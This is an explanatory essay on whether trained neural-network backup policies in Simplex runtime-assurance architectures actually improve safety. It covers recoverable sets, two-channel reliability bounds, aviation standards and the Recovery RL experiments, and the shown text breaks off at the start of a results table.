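# Does a learned backup policy only relocate the trust problem?

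## What a backup policy does and what makes one trustworthy

A backup policy is a controller that takes over an automated system when the policy normally in charge, called the primary policy, is about to bring it into danger. A policy is any rule that determines the system's next action from its current situation, such as a few lines of code, a trained neural network, or even a human pilot. Engineers add a backup because the best-performing primary is often the one nobody can show to be safe. The argument for safety can then rest on the backup, which for most of the idea's history was simple enough for an engineer to prove safe. Some recent designs use a trained neural network for the backup as well as the primary. Whether such a pairing reduces how much people must trust the system, or only moves that trust from one opaque component to another, depends on what the backup has to get right.

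The F-16 fighter carries a backup of the older kind. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and returned the jet to safe flight less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on such systems, opens with this incident. The pilot was the primary policy, and the backup was a single fixed manoeuvre.

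### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for such a pairing, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The primary policy proposes actions. The backup policy can keep the system safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. The switch monitors the system and selects which policy acts at each control step.

The backup design began in industrial control, without machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to replace control software without shutting down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This made upgrades awkward, because a new version had no effect until most of the copies ran it, and then a single bug could bring down the plant. Their Simplex architecture let new software run with a trusted controller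 standing by. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, inviting audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the design to a plasma deposition process used in making semiconductors.

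*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a simpler case, sorting a list. There are two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody could verify. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange items, and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system uses the slow program, so the list always comes out sorted however the fast program behaves. Controlling a physical system is harder because often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the command leads to a state that the backup could still handle. A command that passes may run even if it is not the correct one.

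The primary therefore need not be correct, but the backup and the switch must be. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, place both in the trusted base of the classic design. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the safety guarantee to hold, and it includes more than these two components. Sha also requires that faults in the primary cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, show what this takes when the primary is a neural network running under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. They put the backup, the switch, the sensing and the actuation in a separate virtual machine, which a hypervisor (a thin layer of software that divides one computer among isolated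 systems) isolates from the primary. The trusted base then also includes the hypervisor and the sensors.

### The recoverable set

A system can be safe at this instant and still be unable to avoid failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switch therefore needs a stricter test of safety than whether anything has gone wrong so far.

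The recoverable set of a backup policy is the set of states from which the policy keeps the system safe from then on. Let A be the set of allowed states (those where the car has not hit the wall), and let φ(t; x) be the state the system reaches after following the backup for a time t from x. The recoverable set R contains every x for which φ(t; x) lies in A for all t ≥ 0. A system that starts in R and follows the backup never leaves R, because the rest of a safe path is also safe. R depends on the backup, though physics limits how large any backup can make it.

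The safety guarantee follows by induction. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, gives the argument for a switch that samples the system at regular intervals. Suppose the system is in R at one sample. The switch computes every state that the primary's proposed command could produce before the next sample. If all of those states are allowed, and every state possible at the next sample lies in R, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, which is safe because the system is still in R. Either way, the system stays safe during the interval and ends it in R, so the same reasoning applies to every later interval, and a system that starts in R stays safe forever.

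That argument doesn't depend on the quality of the primary. The system remains safe even if the primary is badly trained, broken or malicious, but if the primary is bad enough, the backup will be in control most of the time and the system will do little useful work.

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with a backup that only brakes, at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, which is 400/10, or 40 m. R therefore consists of every combination of gap d and speed v for which d is at least v²/10. If the switch acts ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between decisions, so the switch must start the brakes when the gap falls to 42 m. If it leaves the primary in charge at 41 m, the gap will be 39 m at the next decision, and the car will hit the obstacle even if the backup brakes immediately.

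The 42 m threshold still assumes that the primary holds its speed during the step. If the primary could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car might end the step at 20.3 m/s after covering slightly more than 2 m. It would then need 41.2 m to stop, so the threshold would rise to about 43.2 m. The general rule is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control step and to switch as soon as the system is outside the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to groups of robots.

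The switch needs a separate rule for when to hand control back to the primary. As the car slows down, it covers less ground per step, so it soon passes the test again. The primary then regains control, accelerates, and fails the test a moment later. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, warn that rapid alternation between two controllers can destabilise a system even when each is stable alone. Their switch keeps the backup in charge for a minimum time before the primary can return.

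### Three grounds for trusting a backup

So far we have assumed that the backup recovers from the states in R. A proof in advance, a check at the moment of use, or a record of tests can support that assumption.

A proof in advance has the broadest scope of these, since it covers every state in the set, everything the primary might do there, and all future time. Yang and colleagues obtain theirs from a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is positive wherever the system is unsafe, zero or negative at the start, and never increasing while the backup is in control. Under the backup, the function therefore never becomes positive, so the system never becomes unsafe. For the braking car, v²/10 − d is such a function. It is positive once the car has passed the obstacle, and it stays constant while the car brakes at 5 m/s² because both terms shrink at the same rate.

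The weak point is the assumption that the car brakes at 5 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4, the car needs 50 m to stop, and if the backup takes over 42 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at 8 m/s. The algebra is still valid, but only for a car that brakes at 5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees lapse when the real system departs significantly from its model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can cause such a departure, because a damaged machine no longer moves as its designers assumed. An engineer can instead prove safety for a range of braking strengths, but must then always plan for the weakest. Many published designs contain no proof at all. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that it is common to assume a correct backup, and that all the guarantees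 are lost without the verification step.

The second ground is a runtime check. A program simulates the backup from the present state and confirms that every predicted state is allowed and that the path ends in a base set, a small region already proved safe under a simple controller. A car stopped on the shoulder of the road and an aircraft circling in clear air are both in such regions. Ending in the base set allows a few seconds of simulation to support a claim about all later time. The check establishes only that this plan is safe from the present state, not how the backup behaves elsewhere, which is why some architectures accept an unverified backup. It still assumes an accurate model, a correct reading of the present state, a correct checking program that finishes in time, and a sound proof for the base set. Predictions also grow more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run, as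 Hobbs and colleagues note, so a distant base set makes the check less reliable.

Trust based on a record of tests or service does not require a model of the system. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one based on control laws from the Boeing 747. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years, and the 777 is meant to fly only where the simpler controller could keep it stable. The years of service establish a failure rate for the conditions the 747 met. Extending that confidence to a different aircraft is a judgement that goes beyond the record.

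A backup's track record can also be slow to build, because it consists of demands, the occasions on which the backup has to act, and thousands of hours of operation can pass without one. About 300 demands in a row without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the backup fails on fewer than 1 in 100. Commercial aviation, by comparison, requires designers to deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. The 300 demands must also be independent and come from the activation distribution, meaning the spread of states in which the backup is called on. Successes under a different distribution are weaker evidence, and possibly none.

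A less demanding reliability record can still be useful. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew that it was 98% reliable. If that figure is a share of demands, the system fails one time in fifty. That rate would be very poor for an autopilot, but it is very good for a device that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. There are also reasons to trust Auto GCAS besides its record. Its designers verified the recovery manoeuvre beforehand, and in flight the system compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map.

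### Why designers want learned backups

Simple backups are easier to prove safe, but they can often recover from only a few states. When a system's dynamics and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a provably safe backup and its switching rule with a standard optimisation. Mehmood and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Engineers can usually prove that a controller is stable near some resting point, but a switch built around that controller would confine the primary controller to the same small region.

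Proof methods shrink the set further. Many work by overestimating where the system might go, and the overestimate tends to grow with time, so the designer excludes states from which the backup would have recovered. Yang et al. and Maderbacher et al. both identify this as a cause of unnecessary switches.

In the car, a cautious backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. It would then take over from the primary 82 m from an obstacle, and in town traffic an obstacle would be that close most of the time. A backup that could also steer would need far less distance to avoid an obstacle it can go round. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², moving over by 2 m takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 m of road. But a proof for that backup has to cover whatever is in the next lane, tyres that must brake and turn at the same time, and straightening up afterwards.

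Frequent interruptions reduce performance and can also lead people to turn the backup off, which removes its protection. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Engineers can train the more capable backup instead of specifying its behaviour by hand. A learning algorithm can practise on a wide range of dangerous situations and find recoveries that no engineer would have specified. Recovery RL, for example, trains one policy for the task and a second for returning to safety. Designers hope that a learned backup will enlarge the recoverable set and let the primary stay in control for longer. However, the switch depends on where that set ends, and nobody has a formula like v²/10 for that boundary when the backup is a trained network.

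## The case that a learned backup only moves the problem

Engineers add a backup because they cannot verify the primary policy. When they train the backup too, they have two networks that they cannot verify, and a critic can fairly ask what they have gained. The critic's argument runs:

1. Engineers distrust the primary because it is a trained network, and nobody can verify what it will do in every state it may meet.
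2. A learned backup is also a trained network, and nobody can verify what it will do in every state in which it may have to act.
3. A reason for distrusting one component applies unchanged to any other component with the same property, unless something else about that component or its surroundings removes the reason.
4. The safety argument for the whole system rests on the backup, because the architecture assumes nothing about the primary.
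5. Conclusion: the safety argument rests on a component that engineers have the same reason to distrust as the one they set out to guard against.

The learned backup may be excellent, but the objection in this form is that nobody has shown that it is, and giving a network the role of backup does not show it. Premise 4 makes this serious, because the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup can recover from every state in its recoverable set. The switch is also in doubt, because engineers who cannot compute where that set ends have to estimate it from trials.

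Defenders of learned backups reply to premise 3 either that recovering from danger is easier to learn than the primary's task, or that a separate program can check each of the backup's plans before the system follows it.

Both sides often run together three claims: that the backup is as opaque as the primary, that the system is no safer than it was without a backup, and that no guarantee remains. Opacity concerns what people can learn by analysing the network, safety concerns how often the system has accidents, and a guarantee is a proof about a stated model. A completely opaque policy can still recover the system 99 times in 100, as a good human pilot might. Opacity alone does not rule out a guarantee either. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe even with controllers that may be wrong, because it checks plans during operation. Where engineers have neither such a check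 nor a proof, the critic is right that no guarantee remains, but whether the system is safer still has to be judged by comparing accident rates with and without the backup.

### What an unverified backup does to the accident rate

Accidents in a system with a backup come from two places. Either the backup takes over and fails, or the switch never calls it:

accident rate = (demands per hour × chance the backup fails on a demand) + rate of accidents in which the switch never called it

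Opacity limits how well engineers can estimate the backup's chance of failure, but it is not a term in this formula, because that chance has a value whether or not they know it.

Suppose a drone's primary policy, flying alone, would crash 10 times in 10,000 hours. A switch catches 9 of those 10 dangers and also hands control to the backup 11 times when nothing is wrong, so the backup takes over 20 times. If it fails in 1 of those 20 takeovers, it causes one crash, and the danger the switch missed causes another. The total falls from 10 crashes to 2, although nobody has verified any part of the system. A flawless backup would only reduce the total to 1, because the switch would still miss one danger.

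If the backup fails on 9 demands in 20, the total is back to 10, and at any higher failure rate the drone would be safer without it. This assumes that the backup fails as often on unnecessary calls as on necessary ones. The threshold is the share of calls made when the primary would otherwise have crashed, so a switch that makes a larger share of unnecessary calls requires a better backup. In the extreme case, a backup that is a copy of the primary would probably repeat the action that led to the danger and fail on nearly every demand that mattered. The copy is just as opaque as the backup that fails on 1 demand in 20, so opacity can't explain the difference in their failure rates.

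How much evidence the designer needs depends on the claim. If the backup handles six representative demands in a row without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that its chance of failure is below 45%, which is low enough to make this drone safer with the backup than without it. But if backup failures must cause no more than one crash in a billion flight hours, then at 20 demands per 10,000 hours the backup may fail on only one demand in two million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about six million representative demands without a failure, or some three billion hours of ordinary flight. Critics are therefore wrong to say that a learned backup cannot improve safety, but they have a strong case that testing cannot show that it meets the standard of commercial aviation.

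A proof of the backup would leave the other term of the formula unchanged and would not prevent unnecessary calls. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two incidents that show how much can go wrong there. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the flight warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor classified the sensor readings as implausible. It triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were fighting to recover the aircraft. The monitor worked as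 specified, but its designers had mistakenly treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data.

### The possibly perfect channel

The objection's best formal support comes from the same paper, which addresses a problem from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's protection system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. One is a software system of about 100,000 lines, which nobody expected to be free of faults. Its designers had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might plausibly claim its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby asked what an assessor could conclude about the two channels together.

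It is tempting to multiply. If each of two channels fails on one demand in a thousand, the pair would seem to fail on one in a million. But some demands are harder than others for any design, so a failure in one channel makes a failure in the other more likely. For two ordinary channels A and B, the chance that both fail on a random demand is

pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

where pfd is a channel's probability of failure on demand, and θ measures how difficult each demand is for that channel. The covariance term is large when the same demands are hard for both. If one demand in a thousand defeats both channels and neither ever fails otherwise, the pair fails on one in a thousand, and the extra channel has added nothing. Assessors rarely know the covariance and have no easy way to estimate it.

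Littlewood and Rushby avoid the term by asking a different question about channel B. They replace the chance that B fails on a given demand with the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. A perfect channel never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. The derivation is short. The pair fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on this particular demand carries no information about it. The two can therefore be multiplied:

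P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Here p(A) is the chance that A fails on a demand and p(B) is the chance that B is imperfect. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, however reliable B is otherwise.

In practice assessors do not know either probability, and a single worry can affect their beliefs about both. For example, seeing A fail in a test might make them wonder whether the developers had misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume the worst if the doubts prove justified. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the assessors' best estimates with the shared doubts set aside. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection, which gives a bound of about 2 in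 100,000, half of it from C. Making both channels much better would still leave the bound just above 1 in 100,000, because it cannot fall below C. Multiplying the bound by the number of demands per hour gives a failure rate.

Unlike channel A, a primary policy creates demands as well as responding to them, so the paper's analysis of monitored systems is a closer match. In these, one channel operates and a simple monitor raises an alarm when it misbehaves. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P(B), where F is the operating channel's failure rate, P(B) is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures from mechanisms that the two share, such as sensors. The same reasoning extends to a backup policy if B stands for the switch and the backup together. For the drone, F is 1 crash in 1,000 hours, so a 1% chance that this combination is imperfect gives a bound of 1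 crash in 100,000 hours, plus M.

With a learned backup, P(B) is close to 1, so the bound is no better than the drone's crash rate without any backup. P(B) is this high because even a very reliable network, such as one that fails on one demand in ten thousand, is certainly imperfect. A single test failure can refute a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say engineers then have to replace the whole channel. Trained controllers often fail in tests. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to keep groups of simulated F-16s apart, and two aircraft collided when the networks flew without protection.

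Retraining on the failed case does not restore the claim. Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting the probability of imperfection as the share of imperfect programs among all those a given development process might produce. For a short program with a mechanically checked proof, they consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. The proof covers every case, and the remaining doubt concerns the specification and the tools. A retrained network comes from a process that has already produced an imperfect one, and it usually has no proof to offset that evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise limit the product bound to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a network, and a network proved safe in advance would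 count as a verified backup. But Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of deep networks often prevents rigorous guarantees.

This result shows that an assessor loses a simple and defensible calculation when the backup is learned, but the backup may still make the system safer. The bound ignores everything an imperfect backup does well. The drone's bound is 10 crashes in 10,000 hours, while its actual rate is 2. Littlewood and Rushby themselves think it unfair to conclude that diverse channels bring no benefit because their failures are not independent. By the time they wrote, Airbus flight control systems with diverse software had accumulated an enormous amount of service, apparently without a critical failure where diversity was in use. Experiments had also found considerable benefits on average, but assessors had no way to say how much a particular system had gained. One option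 is to judge the pair as a whole. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how an assessor can update a cautious estimate for two diverse channels after a run of demands without a system failure, but this requires the long test runs that a proof would have avoided.

### Who requires a verified backup

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought. The first requires heavy verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, so that an advanced primary can fly without meeting the usual standards. The second makes no assumptions about the backup. The system simulates the backup's plan during operation and, if the new plan is unsafe, follows the last one that passed. Both schools allow formal guarantees, but not for a learned backup that is neither verified in advance nor checked during operation, and the objection properly applies to that arrangement.

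Aviation standards mostly take the approach of verifying the backup. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269), published by the standards body ASTM International in 2021, covers drones containing software that was not developed to normal aerospace standards. It calls such software a "complex function" and gives machine learning as one example. The backup, which it calls a recovery function, must be "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence shows an acceptable level of rigour. A trained network without that evidence would itself be a complex function, which is what a recovery function is meant to contain.

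In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking of the group that drafted this edition. The designer works out what level of assurance the primary's job would normally require, then holds the backup, monitor and switch to that level. If the job needs level A, the highest in aviation, so does the backup. The backup may perform less well than the primary, but it has to work safely throughout the primary's range of operation. The designer compares that range, point by point, with the states that the monitors and backups cover, and must either fill any gap or forbid the aircraft to operate there. A learned backup makes this comparison difficult, because the designer has to make a claim about every point in the range and tests sample only some of them.

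These rules deliberately move the burden of trust from one component to another. Guidelines for larger aircraft allow a similar trade. Littlewood and Rushby report that designers can reach level A with a working channel built only to level C, provided that a level A monitor watches it. Moving the burden is worthwhile when the component that receives it is easier to verify. The critic objects that a learned backup may be no easier to verify.

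F3269 addresses that complaint by requiring evidence for a component, not by banning neural networks. The amount of evidence depends on a safety assessment. Similarly, Nagarajan and colleagues explain that European regulators can scale the requirements for medium-risk drone flights to the mission, so a flight over empty fields need not meet the same requirements as one over a town. ASTM International also allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Nobody can prove a pilot correct or state the exact rule a pilot follows, so opacity alone can't disqualify a backup under the standard. But pilots are trained and examined under an established system, and a network would need comparably strong evidence.

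### Must the backup have a backup?

If engineers must add a backup to every component they cannot verify, a learned backup needs a backup of its own. If that one is learned too, it needs another, and so on. Critics can present this regress as proof that learned backups never solve anything.

The regress stops at any layer that people have a reason to trust besides another layer behind it. This could be a proved controller, or a plan that has passed a reliable check and ends in a base set, such as a stop on the shoulder of the road. Engineers also don't always need certainty. If good enough tests show that two learned layers bring the accident rate below the level acceptable for the application, there is no logical need for a third.

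Adding learned layers is still a poor way to reach very low accident rates. Three backups that each fail on 1 demand in 20 would all fail together on 1 in 8,000 if their failures were independent. But if 1 demand in 200 defeats every network trained the same way, adding more of them cannot bring the failure rate below 1 in 200. Each layer also has to detect the previous one's failure in time to act.

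Some designs with many backups look like a regress but aren't one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with a separate monitor and backup for each level of control, from keeping the aircraft stable to assigning its missions. Each backup guards a different function, and none is there to cover for another backup's failure. Other designs offer several recoveries at the same level, which makes the switching logic harder to verify. For example, a drone about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary may have to avoid the ground first, and cross the boundary in doing so.

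Putting a simple, proved backup behind the learned one would end the regress, but it would also remove the learned backup's advantage. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s has a braking backup that must take over at least 42 m from an obstacle. A learned backup that steers round the obstacle might need only 20 m. If the brakes stand by in case the steering fails, they can save the car only if they take over by 42 m, so the switch has to apply them there whichever policy is driving. The learned backup therefore never gets to use the road between 42 m and 20 m, which was the reason for training it.

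The same holds for any proved backup in this position. Its guarantee covers only its recoverable set, so a system that keeps the guarantee can never leave that set, however many more states the learned backup could handle. Inside the set, a learned backup can still help, for instance by slowing the car gently before hard braking is needed. If engineers let the learned backup continue past 42 m, they gain the extra range but lose the guarantee there. To keep both, they need some assurance that the learned backup's own recoveries work.

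## The case that a backup is easier to get right than the policy it protects

Some defenders of learned backups argue that the backup's job is much easier than the primary policy's. The primary has to do everything the system is for, whereas the backup only has to keep the system safe for a while. If that makes the backup easier to train, a method that produces an unreliable primary might still produce a reliable backup. Engineers would then have a reason to trust the backup more, even though both are opaque networks. The argument depends on what the backup has to do, which states it encounters, and how hard it is to check.

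The backup has a narrower task. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) say in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* that recovery controllers are generally easier to design than the controllers they protect, because nobody expects them to carry out the mission well. Their example is a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes learned backups as especially useful when the line between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best way of doing the whole task. This claim holds only if the system can become safe without the skills the mission requires. The drone can do so with its parachute, but an airliner has no parachute, so its backup would still have to be able to land.

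The backup also meets a narrower range of states than the primary policy. It acts only near danger and only until the danger has passed, so designers can focus all of its training there. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained backups for four simulated robot tasks on just 120 recorded recoveries each, all from states close to failure. This advantage depends on the training covering the states in which the backup takes over. Those states depend on both the primary policy, which gets the system into danger, and the switch that activates the backup. If either changes much after training, the backup may meet states that its training didn't cover.

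Finally, a backup may be easier to check. A tester can judge it against a short list of forbidden outcomes, such as a collision or a fall, and can start a simulation close to danger instead of waiting for danger to arise. Lazarus and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the switch. They assume that predicting whether an aircraft will stay safe for a short time is far simpler than flying it along a planned route. Their switch is therefore a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as the aircraft's velocity, the wind, and the distance to the edge of its permitted area, so an engineer can inspect and verify it. A backup is easier to check only if engineers can list every forbidden outcome, the harm from a bad recovery appears within the trial, and the simulated dangers resemble the real ones.

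### How Recovery RL works

The best-known attempt to build on these ideas comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A robot that learns this way will try harmful actions along with useful ones. The usual remedy is to train one policy both to do the task and to avoid violations, which are events the designer has forbidden. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) argues that these aims conflict during training and gives each its own policy. The primary policy learns only to earn the task reward, while the backup, called the recovery policy, learns only to lower the risk of a violation.

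The method begins before the robot starts on its task, when engineers make it break the rules under supervision and record the violations. The record doesn't have to show the robot succeeding at anything. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. One such dataset had 8,000 steps, 455 of which contained a violation.

From this record, the engineers train a safety critic. (In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that scores actions.) The score Q estimates how likely a violation is if the robot takes action a in state s, with nearer violations counting for more:

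Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) × γ × E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is 1 if the state at time t is a violation and 0 if it is not, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is an average over what may happen next. A violation scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the average score of the states that may follow it. The factor (1 − cₜ) ends the calculation at the first violation because the attempt ends there. If γ were 1, the score would be the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller γ, a state scores γᵏ if a violation is certain to happen exactly k steps later.

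A threshold ε on this score serves as the switch. At each step the primary proposes an action, and the system chooses as follows:

- if Q(s, proposed action) ≤ ε, it carries out the proposed action;
- if Q(s, proposed action) > ε, it carries out the backup's action instead.

Even when the critic's scores are exactly right, the threshold ε does not limit the probability of an accident. In one of the navigation tasks, the discount factor γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. A collision certain to happen in five steps scores 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the backup takes over, but one certain to happen in six steps scores 0.26, so the primary policy stays in control. The same settings allow an action with a one-in-three chance of a collision on the next step, provided there is no risk after that, because 0.8 × 1/3 is about 0.27.

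Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of backup. One is a network trained to output actions with lower scores. The other uses a learned model of how the robot moves to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then begins the sequence with the lowest total score. The critic, the backup and the primary all keep learning while the robot works on its task. When the backup overrides the primary, the system records the outcome as if the primary's proposal had caused it, so the primary learns the consequences of proposing dangerous actions. Without this step, the robot rarely completed the task.

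The critic's score describes the primary and backup working together, whereas the recoverable set of the Simplex architecture depends on the backup alone. A high score may mean that the backup could not recover, or that it could but the primary would soon endanger the system again. *RECREG* (2026), a later method, points out this difference and lets the primary act only in states from which the backup alone would probably keep the system safe.

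### What the experiments found

The simulated experiments covered six tasks. In three, a point moved across a plane past obstacles or walls, and a fourth was a maze in which the policies received only camera images as input. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, in one case with another arm moving in and out of the way. The researchers ran each method ten times on each task. They compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both the task and safety, and with one that ignored safety. Four of the five used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of using a separate policy for safety.

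The measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The other methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations. In the block task with the moving arm, however, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the next best method. In both block tasks, only the backup that planned with a learned model did much better than the other methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

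The Recovery RL experiments also included a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using overhead camera images, it had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to constraint violations was three times that of the next best method. This evidence is much weaker than the simulation results, because each method had only three runs and Recovery RL was compared with only the method that ignored safety and one of the five others.

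On the block task without the moving arm, performance fell sharply when the researchers left out training on the recorded violations, but much less when they stopped updating the critic and backup during the task. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000.

Violations continued under Recovery RL, and the researchers recorded whether the backup was in control each time. This separates the two terms of the accident formula, failed recoveries and missed calls. On the block task without the moving arm, the backup was already in control for at least 95% of violations. With the moving arm, the figure was 55% for one kind of backup and 27% for the other. On the surgical robot it was zero. A better backup would not have prevented any of those violations, because the critic did not detect the danger in time to call it. The high figures are harder to interpret, because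 a call that comes too late for any recovery counts as a failure of the backup. Thananjeyan and colleagues still find them encouraging, since a critic that detects most dangers could call a human in tasks where a good backup is hard to train.

### Errors in a learned switch

Recovery RL also uses a trained network for the switch, so neither of the components that the Simplex guarantee depends on is verified. Lazarus and colleagues trained their switch too, but kept it simple enough to verify and assumed that the backup had already been verified. A learned critic can overestimate or underestimate risk, and the two errors have different consequences.

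An optimistic critic scores a dangerous action too low, so the primary stays in control when it should not. The score may never rise above the threshold, in which case the backup never takes over and the violation happens, or it may rise too late. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inertia and delay can make a violation unavoidable by the time the backup takes over.

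An optimistic critic also harms the backup, which learns from the same scores. If the critic wrongly rates a region as safe, the backup learns to head for it, and the switch does not intervene there. Both components then fail in the same place. Littlewood and Rushby's covariance term measures this kind of shared failure, which is more likely when the components share a critic.

A pessimistic critic rates safe actions as too risky, so the backup interrupts the primary policy unnecessarily. For the drone with the parachute, one such mistake ends the mission. Other systems lose only time, but each unnecessary call is another occasion on which the backup might fail. Even a perfectly accurate switch can be overcautious. Miller and colleagues show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can interrupt the primary when it would have done no harm.

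Pessimistic errors can also last longer than optimistic ones, because the switch blocks the actions that would have turned out to be harmless. An optimistic error tends to lead to a violation, which enters the training data and raises the score. Recovery RL deliberately leans towards pessimism by training two critics and using the higher score. But when the researchers set γ too high, the risk spread so far from the obstacles that the critic's scores hardly distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

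### Later versions of the method

Several groups have since tried to improve the switch. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) address the delay between checks. A robot often carries out one decision as a series of small movements, and an action that looked safe at the start can become dangerous along the way. In their navigation task, one decision could move the robot 3 units, in steps of 0.2. Their critic checks every step and can interrupt the movement, and they report significantly fewer violations than with one check per decision. However, a critic trained mostly on large movements was poor at judging small ones, so they had to add small movements to the training data.

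Li and colleagues replace the single score with a learned world model that predicts the next few steps and any failures in them. They train the backup on recorded recoveries and then leave it unchanged while the primary learns. Failures fell by 43.6% on average in simulation and by 73.1% across three tasks on a real robot arm, compared with the same learning method without a critic or backup. When they replaced the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's, failures rose on all four simulated tasks, and by 92% on a task of knocking a ball into a goal.

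Li and colleagues also tried planning recoveries with the world model instead of using the trained backup, but this more than doubled the number of failures on the ball task. In Recovery RL's block tasks, however, planning had worked better than a trained network. One likely reason is that Recovery RL's network learned only from the critic's scores, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs on examples of successful recoveries, which they say would be hard to discover by planning alone.

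Another approach calls the backup when the critic's risk estimate is uncertain, as well as when it is high. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that outputs a risk score and an estimate of how little relevant data supports that score. Shithil and Liu tested this critic and an ordinary one with the same backup, so any difference in results comes from when the backup is called. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run.

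| | Removing a block (simulated) | Moving a nut (simulated) | Inserting a USB plug (real robot) |
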